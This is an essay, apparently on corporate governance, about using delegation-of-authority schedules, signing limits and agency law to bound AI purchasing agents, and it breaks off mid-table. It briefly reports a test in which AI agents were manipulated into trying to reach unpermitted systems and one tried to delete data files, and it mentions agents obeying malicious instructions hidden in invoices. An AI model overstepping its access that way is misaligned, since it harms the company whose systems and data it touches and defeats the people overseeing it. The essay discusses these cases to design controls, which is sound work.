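# Delegation-of-authority schedules and signing limits as a model for bounding AI agents

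## What a delegation-of-authority schedule is and how to read one

A delegation-of-authority schedule is a written table that shows which role in an organization may approve which kind of decision, up to what amount and with whose agreement. Companies, universities, charities and public agencies use them under names such as scheme of delegation, signature policy and DOA policy. The approval limit, or signing limit, is the largest amount a role may approve alone.

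The need for such a table comes from a mismatch. The power to commit an organization starts with one person or body at the top, while the occasions for using it turn up all over the building. At North Carolina State University, for instance, state law and the university system's code give the chancellor full executive power, including the power to sign contracts that bind the university. Under NC State's regulation on contracts, the chancellor passes parts of that power to other officials, some of whom hold it at second hand. A company's board is in much the same position. It cannot read every order for laboratory glassware, and it would judge most of them badly if it tried, since the people who know what the laboratory needs work in the laboratory. So the board keeps a few decisions for itself, hands the rest down and puts a ceiling on each handover. (Whether outsiders may rely on the handover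 is a question of agency law.)

### Reading a real schedule

The University of Surrey's *Scheme of Delegation* (2025) is a convenient example because the university publishes it in full and it is only ten pages long. Authority starts with the Council, the governing body, which delegates daily operation to the Vice-Chancellor, the chief executive. The Vice-Chancellor then delegates to the senior executives. The Council cannot delegate five matters: appointing the Vice-Chancellor, amending the charter, approving the budget, approving the audited accounts and appointing the external auditor. These are reserved matters, decisions that need higher approval whatever their amount.

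Four rows show how the rest works.

| Row | Kind of decision | Amount | Final approval | Recommendation needed first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.1 | Buying goods and services within an agreed budget | Over £10m | Council | |
| | | £5m to £10m | Vice-Chancellor with the Executive Board | |
| | | £2m to £5m | Chief Operating Officer | |
| | | £500,000 to £2m | Chief Financial Officer | |
| | | £100,000 to £500,000 | Any Executive Board member | |
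| | | Below £100,000 | Set in the finance system and purchasing procedure | |
| 12.2 | Spending beyond an agreed budget | Any | Executive Board | |
| 3.9 | Buying or disposing of land and buildings, including leases | Over £5m | Council | Finance Committee |
| | | £1m to £5m | Finance Committee | Executive Board |
| | | Up to £1m | Chief Operating Officer | |
| 3.26 | Starting litigation outside the normal course of business | Any | Vice-Chancellor | General Counsel |

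Suppose a department wants a £3 million microscope. If its budget covers the price, the Chief Operating Officer can approve the purchase alone. If not, the request goes to the Executive Board. A request for a £3 million building goes to the Finance Committee, but only after the Executive Board has recommended it. All three requests are for the same sum, so a reader can't identify the approver from the amount column alone.

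A signing limit needs a definition of the amount it applies to. In row 12.1, Surrey counts the total committed cost over the life of a project and its associated contracts, including VAT. A software licence at £150,000 a year for four years therefore counts as £600,000, which exceeds an ordinary Executive Board member's limit and needs the Chief Financial Officer's approval. The row limits the commitment, meaning the act that obliges the organization to pay or perform later, regardless of the size of the first bill.

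Surrey mostly names one final approver and sometimes asks for a recommendation beforehand. Other schedules require several signatures. Under Upper Iowa University's *Authorized Signatures Policy*, a commitment between $50,001 and $100,000 needs three signatures, including one from the chair or vice chair of the board. A second scale in the policy covers contract length, and any contract over eight years goes to the full board of trustees. Both scales apply at once, so a contract for less than a year still goes to the trustees if it exceeds $100,000.

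Exclusions tend to appear in the notes. At the University of Connecticut, deans may sign academic contracts worth less than $250,000, but a footnote excludes leases and purchase and sale agreements. The general counsel may sign legal contracts of "any amount", but under two other notes, the general counsel must first consult the president or the board chair on contracts above $250,000, and contracts of $1 million or more may need the board's prior approval.

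Surrey's governors acknowledge in their general principles that money is also an imperfect measure of danger, and they grade some decisions by risk instead. The row for partnerships with other institutions lists no amount. High-risk partnerships go to the Vice-Chancellor and the Executive Board, and medium-risk ones go to the Provost.

Even a careful schedule has gaps, which readers fill without much noticing. Row 13.1 of Surrey's scheme covers consultancy and similar services that the university sells. A head of school may approve low-risk work below £50,000, and an executive dean may approve medium-risk work below £250,000. Low-risk work worth £100,000 fits neither description, though any sensible member of staff would send it to the executive dean. The general principles create a similar problem. They send purchases between £1 million and £5 million to the Executive Board "unless otherwise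 stated", and row 12.1 does state otherwise. Someone who knows the university can quickly work out what to do or phone a colleague to ask.

### The four steps of a purchase

Approving a purchase and paying for it are different acts, and a typical purchase has four steps.

1. Someone approves the commitment, and the organization places the order or signs the contract. The definition in the European Union's financial rules, which the European Union Agency for Railways reproduces under *Legal commitment*, turns on the same point: an official creates an obligation, and a payment follows from it.
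2. Someone approves the invoice, after checking that the goods arrived and that the price matches the order.
3. Someone releases the payment from the bank account.
4. Someone records the transaction in the books.

The first step should require the most approval, because once the contract exists the organization owes the money. Under Upper Iowa's policy, an $80,000 contract needs three signatures, but an invoice under that contract needs only one if the contract or purchase order is attached. An invoice without either document needs the full set of signatures. Some organizations also set a separate limit for the third step. At Partnership Learning, a British school trust, the *Scheme of Financial Delegation* requires both the chief executive and the director of finance to sign any payment above £50,000, and the supporting documents must show that someone approved the purchase under the ordering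 limits. Physically signing a contract matters less than approving it, and at Surrey whoever approves a contract may ask someone else to sign it.

Separation of duties means dividing this process so that no one party can start, approve, carry out and record the same transaction. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, makes this a standard for federal agencies. Its *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025) tells managers to separate authorizing transactions, processing and recording them, reviewing them, and handling the related assets.

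The steps are kept separate because someone who holds two of them can commit fraud alone. A buyer who approves orders and confirms deliveries can order from a cousin's firm and vouch for boxes that never came. A clerk who approves invoices and releases payments can pay a fake invoice with no order behind it. A treasurer who releases payments and keeps the books can transfer money to a private account and record it as rent. If a different person holds each step, all of these schemes need an accomplice. Separation can also catch honest mistakes, because the person checking the invoice against the delivery may notice an extra zero.

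GAO acknowledges that two or more employees can still collude to get around separation of duties. It also accepts that small offices may lack the people to divide the work, and asks them for alternative controls in that case. Any office can adopt at least one form of separation used at Upper Iowa, where no signatory may approve their own reimbursement and someone at least one level higher must do it.

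### What the schedule is for

A schedule serves four purposes, which are in tension with one another. It limits the loss from error. A Chief Financial Officer at Surrey who misjudges a purchase can lose at most about £2 million on that decision, and the agreed budget limits the total across such decisions. It also limits fraud, and GAO calls proper authorization "the principal means of assuring that only valid transactions" go ahead. It assigns decisions to the people with the relevant knowledge. Finally, it makes responsibility traceable, so anyone who later asks why the university bought the microscope can find the person who approved it.

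Lower limits help with the first two purposes but hurt the third, because they push decisions up to busy people who know less about the matter and make the queue longer.

In accounting, delegation-of-authority schedules are part of internal control, the processes by which a board and its managers try to keep operations, reporting and legal compliance reliable. The usual framework for internal control comes from COSO, the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission, a joint initiative of five American accounting and finance associations. COSO issued the framework in 1992 and updated it in 2013 (Center for Audit Quality, *Guide to Internal Control Over Financial Reporting*, 2019). It has five components (control environment, risk assessment, control activities, information and communication, and monitoring) and 17 principles under them. Principle 3, on structure, authority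 and responsibility, is the most obvious place for a schedule. Principle 10, on selecting control activities, covers the approvals themselves.

Companies listed in the United States also have a legal reason to keep a schedule. Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which OpenJurist reproduces as *15 USC 7262*, requires management to assess the company's internal control over financial reporting in each annual report. As enacted, the section also required the company's auditor to attest to that assessment, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002*. Under the Securities and Exchange Commission's rule, *§ 240.13a-15 Controls and procedures*, management must base its yearly evaluation on a recognized control framework, and the controls must give reasonable assurance that the company spends money only "in accordance with authorizations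 of management and directors". The rule does not prescribe a schedule, but a company without one would have a hard time showing an auditor what its directors had authorized.

### How common schedules are, and how well they work

Most large organizations seem to have a delegation-of-authority policy. For *The delegation edge* (2025), EY and the Society for Corporate Governance surveyed more than 200 of the Society's members, including general counsels and corporate secretaries, and found that nearly 90% of their companies had one. But only 40% reported regular training on updates to the policy, and 49% had no formal materiality policy, which would define what counts as a large amount. Respondents most often named insufficient training as a difficulty (36%).

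The best-known figure on effectiveness comes from APQC, a benchmarking organization that published *Delegation of Authority Policy Practices* (2024). APQC's research lead, Kelley Pruetz, wrote for CFO.com that 71% of the finance leaders in its survey called their policy effective and 29% did not. The share was 75% among respondents who involved senior management and 59% among those who didn't. APQC's *Delegation of Authority* reports 311 respondents and a similar difference for software. Among organizations with an enterprise resource planning system, which can block an order over the limit, 75% rated their policy effective, compared with 64% of the others.

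These numbers are fairly weak evidence. Members of a governance society are more likely than most people to work somewhere with a governance policy, and many of the finance leaders help run the rules they were rating. Neither survey compared losses, frauds or delays in organizations with and without schedules. The software gap could mean that automatic blocking works, or just that better-run firms buy better systems. The surveys do show that the practice is widespread and that its users mostly approve of it. The argument that it prevents losses depends more on how the four steps work than on the survey data.

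### When the holder of the limit is software

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to choose and carry out steps, such as placing orders or making payments, toward a goal. Older office automation instead follows rules that a programmer wrote in advance. An instance is one running copy of an agent, and many instances can run at once from the same model.

COSO has begun to adapt its framework to such systems. Its *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026), released on February 23 according to Deloitte, includes an example of an agent that reconciles accounts. The agent may post a match without review only when its confidence exceeds a tested threshold and no policy exception applies. Everything else goes to a queue for human review, and several parties must approve any change to the threshold. The example has most of the parts of a schedule: a kind of decision,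 a limit, a route for whatever falls outside the limit, and one reserved matter, which is changing the threshold. The limit is unusual because it is based on confidence, whereas a human schedule would base it on money. Unless a policy exception sets an amount, the same rule applies to a £40 match and a £4 million match. COSO offers the example as an illustration and gives no results from a company that runs such an agent.

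Bucci and Lu raise a more basic difficulty in *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, an early draft for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, a digital identity standards body. They separate capability from authority. An employee with a $5,000 limit may be able to sign for $50,000 and still know that this is forbidden. Software with the same access will do whatever that access allows unless somebody has built a check that stops it. They add that delegation rules developed around people who could interpret an unclear instruction, ask about it or decline to act, and that automated systems lack this judgment.

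The last claim fits rule-following bots better than current agents. An agent built on a language model can read Surrey's row 13.1, detect the gap and refer the £100,000 job to a human. It can also fill the gap itself, and do so differently from one day to the next. COSO assumes that the output of these models is probabilistic and can be "confidently wrong", so the doubt is about reliability. In one respect an agent may be easier to delegate to than a person, because its operator can put the entire schedule in front of it at every decision.

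The other parts of the schedule also depend on facts about people. A limit on each decision contains error partly because a manager makes only so many decisions in a day. Separation of duties works because an accomplice is hard to find and has a job to lose. A name in the approval column is useful because someone can call that person to account. An agent with a signing limit may work at any hour, in a hundred instances, with no job to lose. Applying the schedule to agents therefore requires working out which of its features depend on the holder being a person.

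## Deciding who holds the authority when an AI agent acts

An organization has to decide whose name to enter in the schedule before it can write a row for an AI agent. It can list the agent as a role with its own approval limit, or it can leave the agent out and treat it as a tool. If the agent is a tool, each order it places counts as a named person's order and has to fit within that person's limit.

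Suppose a company uses an agent to buy laboratory supplies, and the company's head of purchasing may approve orders up to $50,000. Under the first option, the company adds a line to the schedule, such as "purchasing agent, supplies within budget, up to $10,000". Under the second, the schedule stays as it is and the head of purchasing turns the agent on. When the agent orders $8,000 of reagents, the company records the order as made by the head of purchasing.

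### A role or a tool

The main argument for a separate role is that it keeps the records accurate. If the agent uses the head of purchasing's login, the records show that a person approved an order that perhaps no person saw, and an investigator can't tell which of the two placed it. In its *Response to Consultation*, a July 2026 letter to the Financial Stability Board (FSB), JPMorgan Chase asks firms to keep an agent's actions distinguishable from those of people and traditional software. It also suggests recording who invoked, approved, configured or supervised the agent.

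Separation of duties is another reason to give the agent its own row in the schedule. Finance software enforces this separation largely by comparing logins. Suppose the buyer who places orders and the clerk who approves invoices use the same agent, and it acts under the login of whoever is using it. The agent then handles two of the four steps of a purchase, but the software records two different people. If the agent had its own identity, the software could detect the overlap and block it. A separate row is also easier to adjust, since the company can halve the agent's limit after a bad month without changing anyone's job.

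The tool option's advantage is that it creates no new authority. The board already trusts the head of purchasing with $50,000 at a time, and the agent can't raise that limit. One person is responsible for every order, and because the board can question that person, they have a reason to monitor the agent. A small firm can start right away without amending anything. The arrangement also has a human precedent, since Surrey's approvers may have someone else sign a contract without making that person an approver.

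That precedent fits an agent that only fills in the order form after the head of purchasing has picked the microscope. But if the agent picks the supplier, quantity and price, the head of purchasing has delegated a decision, and organizations that keep schedules usually want to control who passes authority to whom. The tool option also tends to give the agent too much authority. Unless someone states a smaller figure, the agent gets the entire $50,000 limit, which the board set for a person who places perhaps ten orders a day.

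Who holds the authority probably varies from agent to agent. JPMorgan Chase distinguishes agents that act as independent identities, agents that represent individuals and agents that work as "privileged system actors", and notes that authorization and accountability differ for each. An assistant that books one executive's travel can work within that executive's limit, but a purchasing agent that serves forty laboratories has no single user whose limit would apply. Privileged agents, such as one with broad access to a company's payment systems, are the hardest to fit into the schedule, because their technical access may exceed what any one row permits.

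For an agent that chooses what to buy, a sensible arrangement combines parts of each option. The agent gets its own identity and its own row, and the row names an accountable owner who answers for what the agent does. The agent's limit should never exceed the owner's, since nobody can properly delegate more authority than they hold. For the laboratory company, the row becomes "purchasing agent, supplies within budget, up to $10,000, accountable owner: head of purchasing".

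### The rise and fall of the "synthetic employee"

In 2026, financial regulators briefly endorsed a much stronger version of the first option. In June, the FSB, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities and international standard-setters, published a consultation draft of *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). The draft listed steps that financial institutions take to oversee AI agents. The last was to adapt human resources controls and processes to agents, as their use grows, "in a way that treats them as synthetic employees".

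The FSB did not spell out what that would involve. TechInformed's *FSB calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* reads the phrase narrowly, as putting identity management, access rights and the assignment of responsibility at the center of governance. The FSB's other proposals support that reading. They include individual identifiers for agents, defined boundaries on their actions and human approval of transactions above a certain value. The FSB added that institutions and individuals "retain ultimate accountability" even when machines do most of the monitoring, so the draft does not make the agent itself answerable.

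About 120 organizations and individuals sent comments, according to the FSB's *Summary of document history* (2026). JPMorgan Chase objected to the phrase. It accepted that some controls on agents may resemble controls on employees, but wanted firms to drop the label and concentrate on the capabilities they need for attribution, accountability and oversight. The Global Financial Markets Association, a trade body for large financial firms, made the same objection in nearly the same words in a letter dated one day earlier (GFMA, 2026). JPMorgan Chase also wrote that it supported many of the trade associations' comments, so the two letters probably shouldn't count as independent opinions. UK Finance, the British banking association, called the suggestion a useful reference point but asked the FSB to present it as an illustration, so that nobody would mistake it for an expected approach.

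The FSB dropped the phrase "synthetic employees" from its final guidance, published on October 15, 2026. According to Reuters' *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026), firms should instead recognize that "AI agents do not reason like humans" and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. The FSB also told firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval. The guidance is voluntary, as DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) notes, so banks may still use the old phrase.

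JPMorgan Chase thought the label distracted from the controls, but the FSB's replacement wording goes further and casts doubt on the controls, because companies can keep personnel rules short only by assuming that people will fill in the rest. A new buyer told to "keep the laboratory stocked and save money where you can" knows, without a written rule, not to buy ten years of gloves just to get a bulk discount. An agent might know this too, but the company would be relying on a guess about how the agent interprets the instruction.

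DIGIT describes a case study from the final guidance in which a large life insurance company tested its agents and found that they could be manipulated into trying to reach systems they had no permission to use. One agent tried to delete data files. This is a single company's test, and employees can be manipulated too, for example by phishing emails. Still, a company that puts an agent through the same induction as a new employee would have little reason to look for this failure.

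The FSB's retreat leaves open whether to treat an agent as a role or a tool. A company can give an agent an identifier, a row in the delegation schedule and an owner without treating it as an employee. But the company can no longer justify giving an agent a junior buyer's $10,000 limit just because the agent does a junior buyer's job, since that limit depends on more than the buyer's competence.

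### What a human limit rests on

Most employees respect a limit they could physically exceed, partly because they are honest and partly because they may face consequences if they don't.

| What backs the limit | What a human buyer risks | Does an AI agent face it? | Can it fall on the accountable owner? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | A bonus or a raise | No, an agent earns nothing | Yes |
| Dismissal | Income, and a good reference | No, though the company can switch it off | Yes |
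| Personal liability | A claim for the loss | No, it owns nothing and nobody can sue it | Mostly for the owner's own carelessness |
| Professional standing | A license or membership | No | Only if the owner belongs to a profession |
| Fear of prosecution | A fine or prison | No | Only for the owner's own crime |

A company can withdraw an AI agent at any time, which protects it from the agent's next bad order, as firing a human buyer would. But the threat of dismissal also discourages a human buyer from placing bad orders in the first place, because the buyer needs the income and wants to keep the job. An agent doesn't need an income, and the company may well replace it with another instance of the same model.

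AI developers train models with rewards and penalties, so an agent may already be disposed to respect limits when a company starts using it. In some agents this disposition may be stronger than in the average employee. But deterrence is supposed to help when that disposition fails, and the company using the agent did not train it and can't add further penalties.

How much this matters depends on the kind of failure. Threats do little to prevent honest errors, and many of an agent's likely failures, such as misreading an invoice or obeying a malicious instruction hidden in one, resemble errors more than theft. A company can also enforce the limit itself with a barrier instead of a threat. *Response to Consultation*, which the fraud practitioner Stephen T submitted to the FSB as an independent respondent, argues that spending caps should sit in software outside the model, where a manipulated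 or mistaken agent can't exceed them "regardless of its reasoning".

A barrier at $10,000 doesn't stop a foolish order for $9,000, though. Within the limit, the company depends on the buyer taking care, which people do partly because they fear the consequences of a mistake. A buyer who isn't sure whether the laboratory still needs the centrifuge will phone and ask, because being wrong would be embarrassing. The agent will ask only if its training or instructions lead it to. The loss of deterrence therefore matters most for orders that the schedule permits and nobody else checks.

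### Can the owner answer for orders nobody saw?

The usual reply is that the company can place all of these pressures on the accountable owner, who will presumably watch the agent carefully to protect their salary, job and reputation. In its letter, JPMorgan Chase recommends "identifiable human ownership" of each agentic system, its approved use, its controls and its material decisions or actions.

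The difficulty is the volume of orders. Suppose the purchasing agent places 3,000 a month. At three minutes each, reading them all would take 150 hours, about a full month's work. The head of purchasing has other duties, and a company that pays someone to read every order saves little by using an agent. So the owner will not see most of the orders. If one in a thousand is bad, three bad orders go out every month under the owner's name.

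Punishing the owner for each of the three bad orders would be unfair and would work badly. If no reasonable check could have caught them, a careful owner would have had the same three as a careless one, so the punishment would depend on luck. Sensible people would refuse to own agents or insist on reading everything. Letting the owner off entirely is no better, because the name in the schedule would then have no practical effect.

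British financial regulation has dealt with a similar problem among humans, since a senior manager at a bank can't watch every trader or loan officer. When the firm breaks a rule, it answers for the breach. Under section 66A of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, regulators can also act against the senior manager responsible for that area, but they have to show that the manager failed to take the steps a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take.

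The same division works for the owner of an AI agent. The head of purchasing can fairly be held responsible for giving the agent the job, setting its limit and instructions, reading a reasonable sample of its orders, and acting when something looks wrong. If the agent has been ordering the wrong reagent for six weeks and the laboratories have complained twice, the head of purchasing has no excuse. But the company should bear the loss from a single bizarre order, much as it would if a normally reliable employee made an odd mistake. JPMorgan Chase makes a related distinction between accountability, which means ownership of the system, and oversight, which means monitoring and intervening, and notes that oversight need not involve a human in real time.

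To answer for an agent, its owner must also be able to see its records, reduce its limit and switch it off without asking permission. The owner also needs enough time to oversee it, which someone who owns forty agents won't have. JPMorgan Chase points out that firms using third-party agents rely on the suppliers for information and technical controls, so what an owner knows may also depend on the model's supplier. An owner can't fairly answer for the effects of a model change they didn't hear about.

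The person who built the agent understands it best, but is an awkward choice of owner because they have an interest in believing that it works. In the June draft, the FSB suggested having staff who took no part in designing a system monitor it once it is deployed, and documenting who is responsible at each stage. The head of purchasing can recognize an unusual order, so a company could make them the owner and have the builders advise. The owner would then be independent of the design but still have access to the builders' knowledge.

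Even with a well-chosen owner, only some of the penalties that back a human's signing limit carry over to an AI agent. Pay cuts and dismissal still work fairly well when the owner fails to supervise the agent. Prosecution barely carries over, because an owner who did nothing criminal can't be prosecuted for what the agent did. A lawsuit against the owner may also recover little, since an agent that runs all night can lose more than a head of purchasing will ever earn. This is one argument for giving agents a lower limit and for not relying on the owner's fear of punishment alone.

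### When the agent signs for more than its limit

The discussion so far has covered who is accountable inside the company, but a supplier wants to know whether the company owes it money. Suppose the purchasing agent, whose limit is $10,000, signs an order for a $40,000 centrifuge from a supplier that has never seen the schedule.

In law, an agent is a person who acts on behalf of another, the principal, and can change the principal's legal position by doing so. This meaning is much older than the one in "AI agent", and the two are not the same. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006) is the American Law Institute's summary of American agency law. Courts often follow it, though they are not bound to. It distinguishes two kinds of authority.

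- Actual authority depends on what the principal has conveyed to the agent. A buyer has it if, given what the company has said and done, the buyer reasonably believes that the company wants the purchase.
- Apparent authority depends on what outsiders may reasonably believe. It exists if the supplier reasonably believes that the buyer has authority, and if that belief can be traced to something the company itself said or did.

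The buyer who signs for $40,000 has read the schedule and so has no actual authority to place the order. But the company gave the buyer a title, an email address and an account with the supplier, and it may have paid for earlier orders without complaint. If buyers with that title normally place orders of this size, the supplier can reasonably assume that this one may too. The company must then pay the supplier despite its schedule, though it can discipline the buyer or recover the loss from the buyer.

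Small changes to the facts would change the result. If the company had told the supplier about the $10,000 limit, the supplier could not reasonably have believed that the buyer had authority to exceed it. A buyer of test tubes who suddenly orders $4 million of equipment should make any supplier suspicious. And if the company learns of the order, then unpacks and uses the centrifuge, it has probably ratified the contract. This means it has approved the purchase after the fact and owes the price, even if the buyer had no authority of either kind.

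A computer program that replaces the buyer cannot be an agent or a principal at common law, according to a comment in the *Restatement*, because both have to be persons. Programs are, at present, "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". On that view, a company whose program places an order has placed the order itself, much as if it had used a fax machine. The company therefore cannot escape the contract by arguing that no agent acted for it, and its private rule about what the program should order does not concern the supplier.

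The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which nearly every American state has adopted, fits this view. Section 14 allows "electronic agents", programs that act without human review, to form a contract even if no individual knew about or reviewed the terms. The drafters had fairly simple automated ordering in mind, and their commentary also calls such programs tools.

The instrument theory fits less well when software chooses the supplier and negotiates the price, because such software can misjudge, unlike a fax machine. Courts might one day apply apparent authority to AI agents by analogy, and ask what the supplier could reasonably believe about the particular agent. This would seldom change the outcome in the $40,000 case, because the company gave the agent access to the account and the supplier had no reason for doubt. The company should therefore expect to owe the $40,000 under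 either approach. If a human buyer exceeds a limit, the company can claim against the buyer for breach of duty. With an AI agent, it can claim only against the accountable owner, if the owner was careless, and against the model's supplier, if the company's contract with that supplier allows it.

British law also protects outsiders by statute. Under section 40 of the Companies Act 2006, when someone deals with a company in good faith, the directors' power to bind the company, or to authorize others to do so, is treated as free of any limit in the company's constitution. The outsider need not inquire about these limits, and the law presumes good faith unless the company proves otherwise. If a company's articles forbid the board to borrow more than £1 million and the board borrows £3 million, the bank can normally enforce the loan.

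Section 40 covers only limits under the company's constitution, mainly the articles of association and shareholders' resolutions. A schedule of signing limits is usually a management document, so a supplier who sold a £40,000 centrifuge to a buyer with a £10,000 limit would rely instead on apparent authority, which English law also recognizes. The section does not deal with software, but it shows how Parliament divided the risk. The company wrote the limit and can enforce it, so the company bears the loss when its own people ignore it.

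*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is the best-known Canadian decision on a company's responsibility for what its AI system tells a customer. Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot said that customers could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Another page on the site correctly stated that the airline did not grant the reduction after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied for the difference, but Air Canada refused.

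Air Canada argued before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". Rivers held the airline responsible for all the information on its website, whether from a static page or a chatbot. He found no reason why Moffatt, the passenger who brought the claim, should have known that one part of the site was accurate and another was not. He ordered Air Canada to pay about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

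The decision is weaker precedent than its fame suggests. The tribunal handles small claims, and its rulings do not bind other courts. Moffatt won on negligent misrepresentation, a claim about careless information, so Rivers did not have to decide whether a chatbot can commit an airline to a contract. The reasoning about the two web pages is still useful for anyone writing a schedule. If a correct public page did not protect Air Canada, a limit kept in an internal file is unlikely to give a company much protection.

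California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 1, 2026, rules out part of Air Canada's argument. A defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend a claim for harm by arguing that the AI caused it autonomously. Other defenses remain, for example that the system did not cause the harm. The law would add little to the centrifuge case, where the supplier wants payment for goods and has suffered no harm in the usual sense. It matters more if the agent's mistake injures someone or gives away a customer's money.

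Reasonable belief may be harder to establish when the supplier uses an agent too, because it is a fact about a mind, and neither side may have had a human looking. Singapore's Court of Appeal faced a simpler version of this problem in *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), after trading programs had exchanged cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine, which ran the exchange, reversed the trades and argued, among other things, that they were void for mistake. To decide whether B2C2, which had gained from the trades, knew of any mistake, the majority examined what its programmer had known when writing the program. It held Quoine liable for the reversal. This approach works for a program that follows fixed rules, but with a language model there may be no programmer who ever considered the price of the goods.

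### Letting suppliers check the limit

If the company owes $40,000 because the supplier did not know the agent's limit, an obvious remedy is to let suppliers check it. One proposal is a public registry where a company would list each agent's identifier, what it may buy, up to what amount and until when, and the accountable owner. Before accepting the centrifuge order, the supplier would look up the agent, see the $10,000 limit and ask for a human signature.

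No one has shown that such a registry works, and the parts of it that exist serve slightly different purposes. Stephen T asks financial institutions to tie each agent to an accountable person or organization and to record whether it may move funds, commit the institution, or pass work to other agents. When an agent acts, the institution should check that the agent's credentials are still valid and that its authorization is current and unaltered. Institutions that deal with other people's agents should verify those too. However, each institution would keep these records in its own inventory, and Stephen T does not propose a public list.

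The payments industry has begun with something closer to a letter of authority. Stephen T cites programs from Google, Mastercard and Visa that use cryptographic signatures to show what a user wanted or who an agent is. In such a system, the purchasing agent could carry a signed statement that the company allows it to buy one centrifuge for up to $10,000. The supplier's software would check the signature without consulting a central list. Stephen T considers these documents useful but insufficient evidence, since a company may also have to show what the agent actually did.

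Signed statements reveal less than a registry does. If a registry publishes a $10,000 limit, every supplier can see how much the agent can spend, and some will quote $9,990. Fraudsters can also see how large a fake invoice can be before a human looks at it. A registry could instead answer only yes or no to a proposed amount, although a patient fraudster could work out the limit by asking repeatedly. Cumulative limits are also harder for a registry to handle, because the amount left changes with every order and a registry that is an hour behind will be wrong.

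The registry's legal effect would depend on whether suppliers have to check it. If they may ignore it, a company gains little from an entry that the supplier never read. Requiring them to check would add a step to every small sale and make suppliers do extra work because the company chose to use an agent. English law once treated outsiders as knowing what was in a company's public filings, and section 40 largely freed them from that burden. A registry that suppliers had to check would bring back a similar burden for dealings with AI agents.

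Germany has run a comparable register for human representatives for over a century. A merchant can grant an employee a broad power of representation called *Prokura*, and must enter it in the commercial register, where anyone can check who holds it. But under section 50 of the German Commercial Code, a limit on that power's scope has no effect against third parties. If a company tells the holder of a *Prokura* not to sign for more than €10,000 and the holder signs a contract for €40,000, the company still owes the €40,000. The register therefore shows whether a person represents the company but omits amounts, so that suppliers don't have to worry about them.

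A registry for AI agents could likewise start by letting a supplier who receives an order from unknown software check whether the company behind it is real and whether the agent belongs to that company. The supplier could then learn the agent's signing limit from a signed statement or private notice.

The laboratory company can already give its regular suppliers private notice. It can write to each one that orders above $10,000 from its purchasing agent are invalid without written confirmation from the head of purchasing, and repeat this on every order form. A supplier that has received the letter will find it hard to claim it reasonably believed the agent had authority to spend $40,000. Suppliers the agent finds for itself won't have received the letter, so for those the company needs a control that stops an unconfirmed order above the limit before it is sent.

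## Setting the amounts, and the matters that need approval whatever the amount

A control that stops orders above a limit is only useful if the limit is sensible. The laboratory company copied its agent's $10,000 limit from a junior buyer's job, and so far it has no better reason for the number.

### What goes into a limit

Instead of calculating their limits, many organizations probably copy an old schedule or another organization's, round the figures and wait for complaints. Calculating a limit means considering the spread of transaction sizes, the loss the organization can absorb, the time and money an approval takes, and what the person in the role can judge.

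The distribution of purchase sizes determines how much approval work a limit saves. Organizations typically make many small purchases and a few large ones that account for most of the money. A limit just above the small purchases removes most of the approvals and still leaves most of the money under review. If the limit falls in the middle of the small purchases, managers still have to approve many routine orders, such as printer paper.

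The loss an organization can absorb has little to do with what it is buying. If a charity with $40,000 in reserves and a university with a large endowment each buy the same $5,000 server, only the charity needs its director to look at the order.

An approval takes time from both the approver and the person who chases them, and it delays the work. The delay is easy to overlook because it has no line in the budget, but it can cost more than the staff time.

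The head of a laboratory can judge whether it needs a $30,000 centrifuge, but probably can't assess a ten-year lease with the same total cost. Limits for people rise with rank partly because senior people have seen more large deals. This reasoning fits AI agents badly. An agent that can check a $400 invoice against its order can probably do the same with a $100,000 invoice, though large invoices are often messier, with staged payments and deductions. The amount is a poor guide to how hard the agent's task is, so an agent's limit has to depend mainly on what a mistake would cost.

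The US federal government makes these trade-offs in public. The Congressional Research Service's *Acquisition Thresholds for Small Business Contractors* explains that federal purchasing thresholds are dollar values at which agencies have to follow different procedures. Below the micro-purchase threshold, an official can use a government purchase card, and Centre Law Group's *Inflation Updates to FAR Thresholds* adds that no competitive quotes are needed. Below the much higher simplified acquisition threshold, agencies can use a shorter set of procedures than large contracts require.

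A final rule in the Federal Register (2025) raised the micro-purchase threshold from $10,000 to $15,000 and the simplified acquisition threshold from $250,000 to $350,000, effective October 1, 2025. These are the latest changes in the government's *Table of effective dates for MPT and SAT*.

The amounts also vary with purpose. The micro-purchase threshold rises to $25,000 inside the United States and $40,000 outside it for purchases that support contingency operations, such as military deployments, or that help defend against certain attacks. Delay could be dangerous in those cases, so the government accepts more risk of a bad purchase. For construction work under federal wage rules, the threshold is $2,000.

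The law requires the government to adjust these thresholds for inflation every five years, according to SmallGovCon's *Finalized Increases to Micro-Purchase, Simplified Acquisition, and Other Thresholds*. Few companies have such a rule, and if a company leaves its schedule unchanged for ten years, inflation tightens every limit in it.

Most company signing limits require an employee to get a more senior person's approval for anything above the limit, whereas federal purchasing thresholds require the buyer to seek more competition and do more paperwork, whoever approves the purchase. This difference helps explain why studies of purchasing limits reach opposite conclusions.

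### A month of invoices

Suppose a firm wants an AI agent to approve and pay its suppliers' invoices. The firm pays 2,000 invoices a month, worth $6.51 million.

| Invoice size | Invoices | Average | Total | Share of value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $1,000 | 1,400 | $400 | $560,000 | 8.6% |
| $1,000 to $10,000 | 450 | $3,000 | $1,350,000 | 20.7% |
| $10,000 to $50,000 | 130 | $20,000 | $2,600,000 | 39.9% |
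| Over $50,000 | 20 | $100,000 | $2,000,000 | 30.7% |

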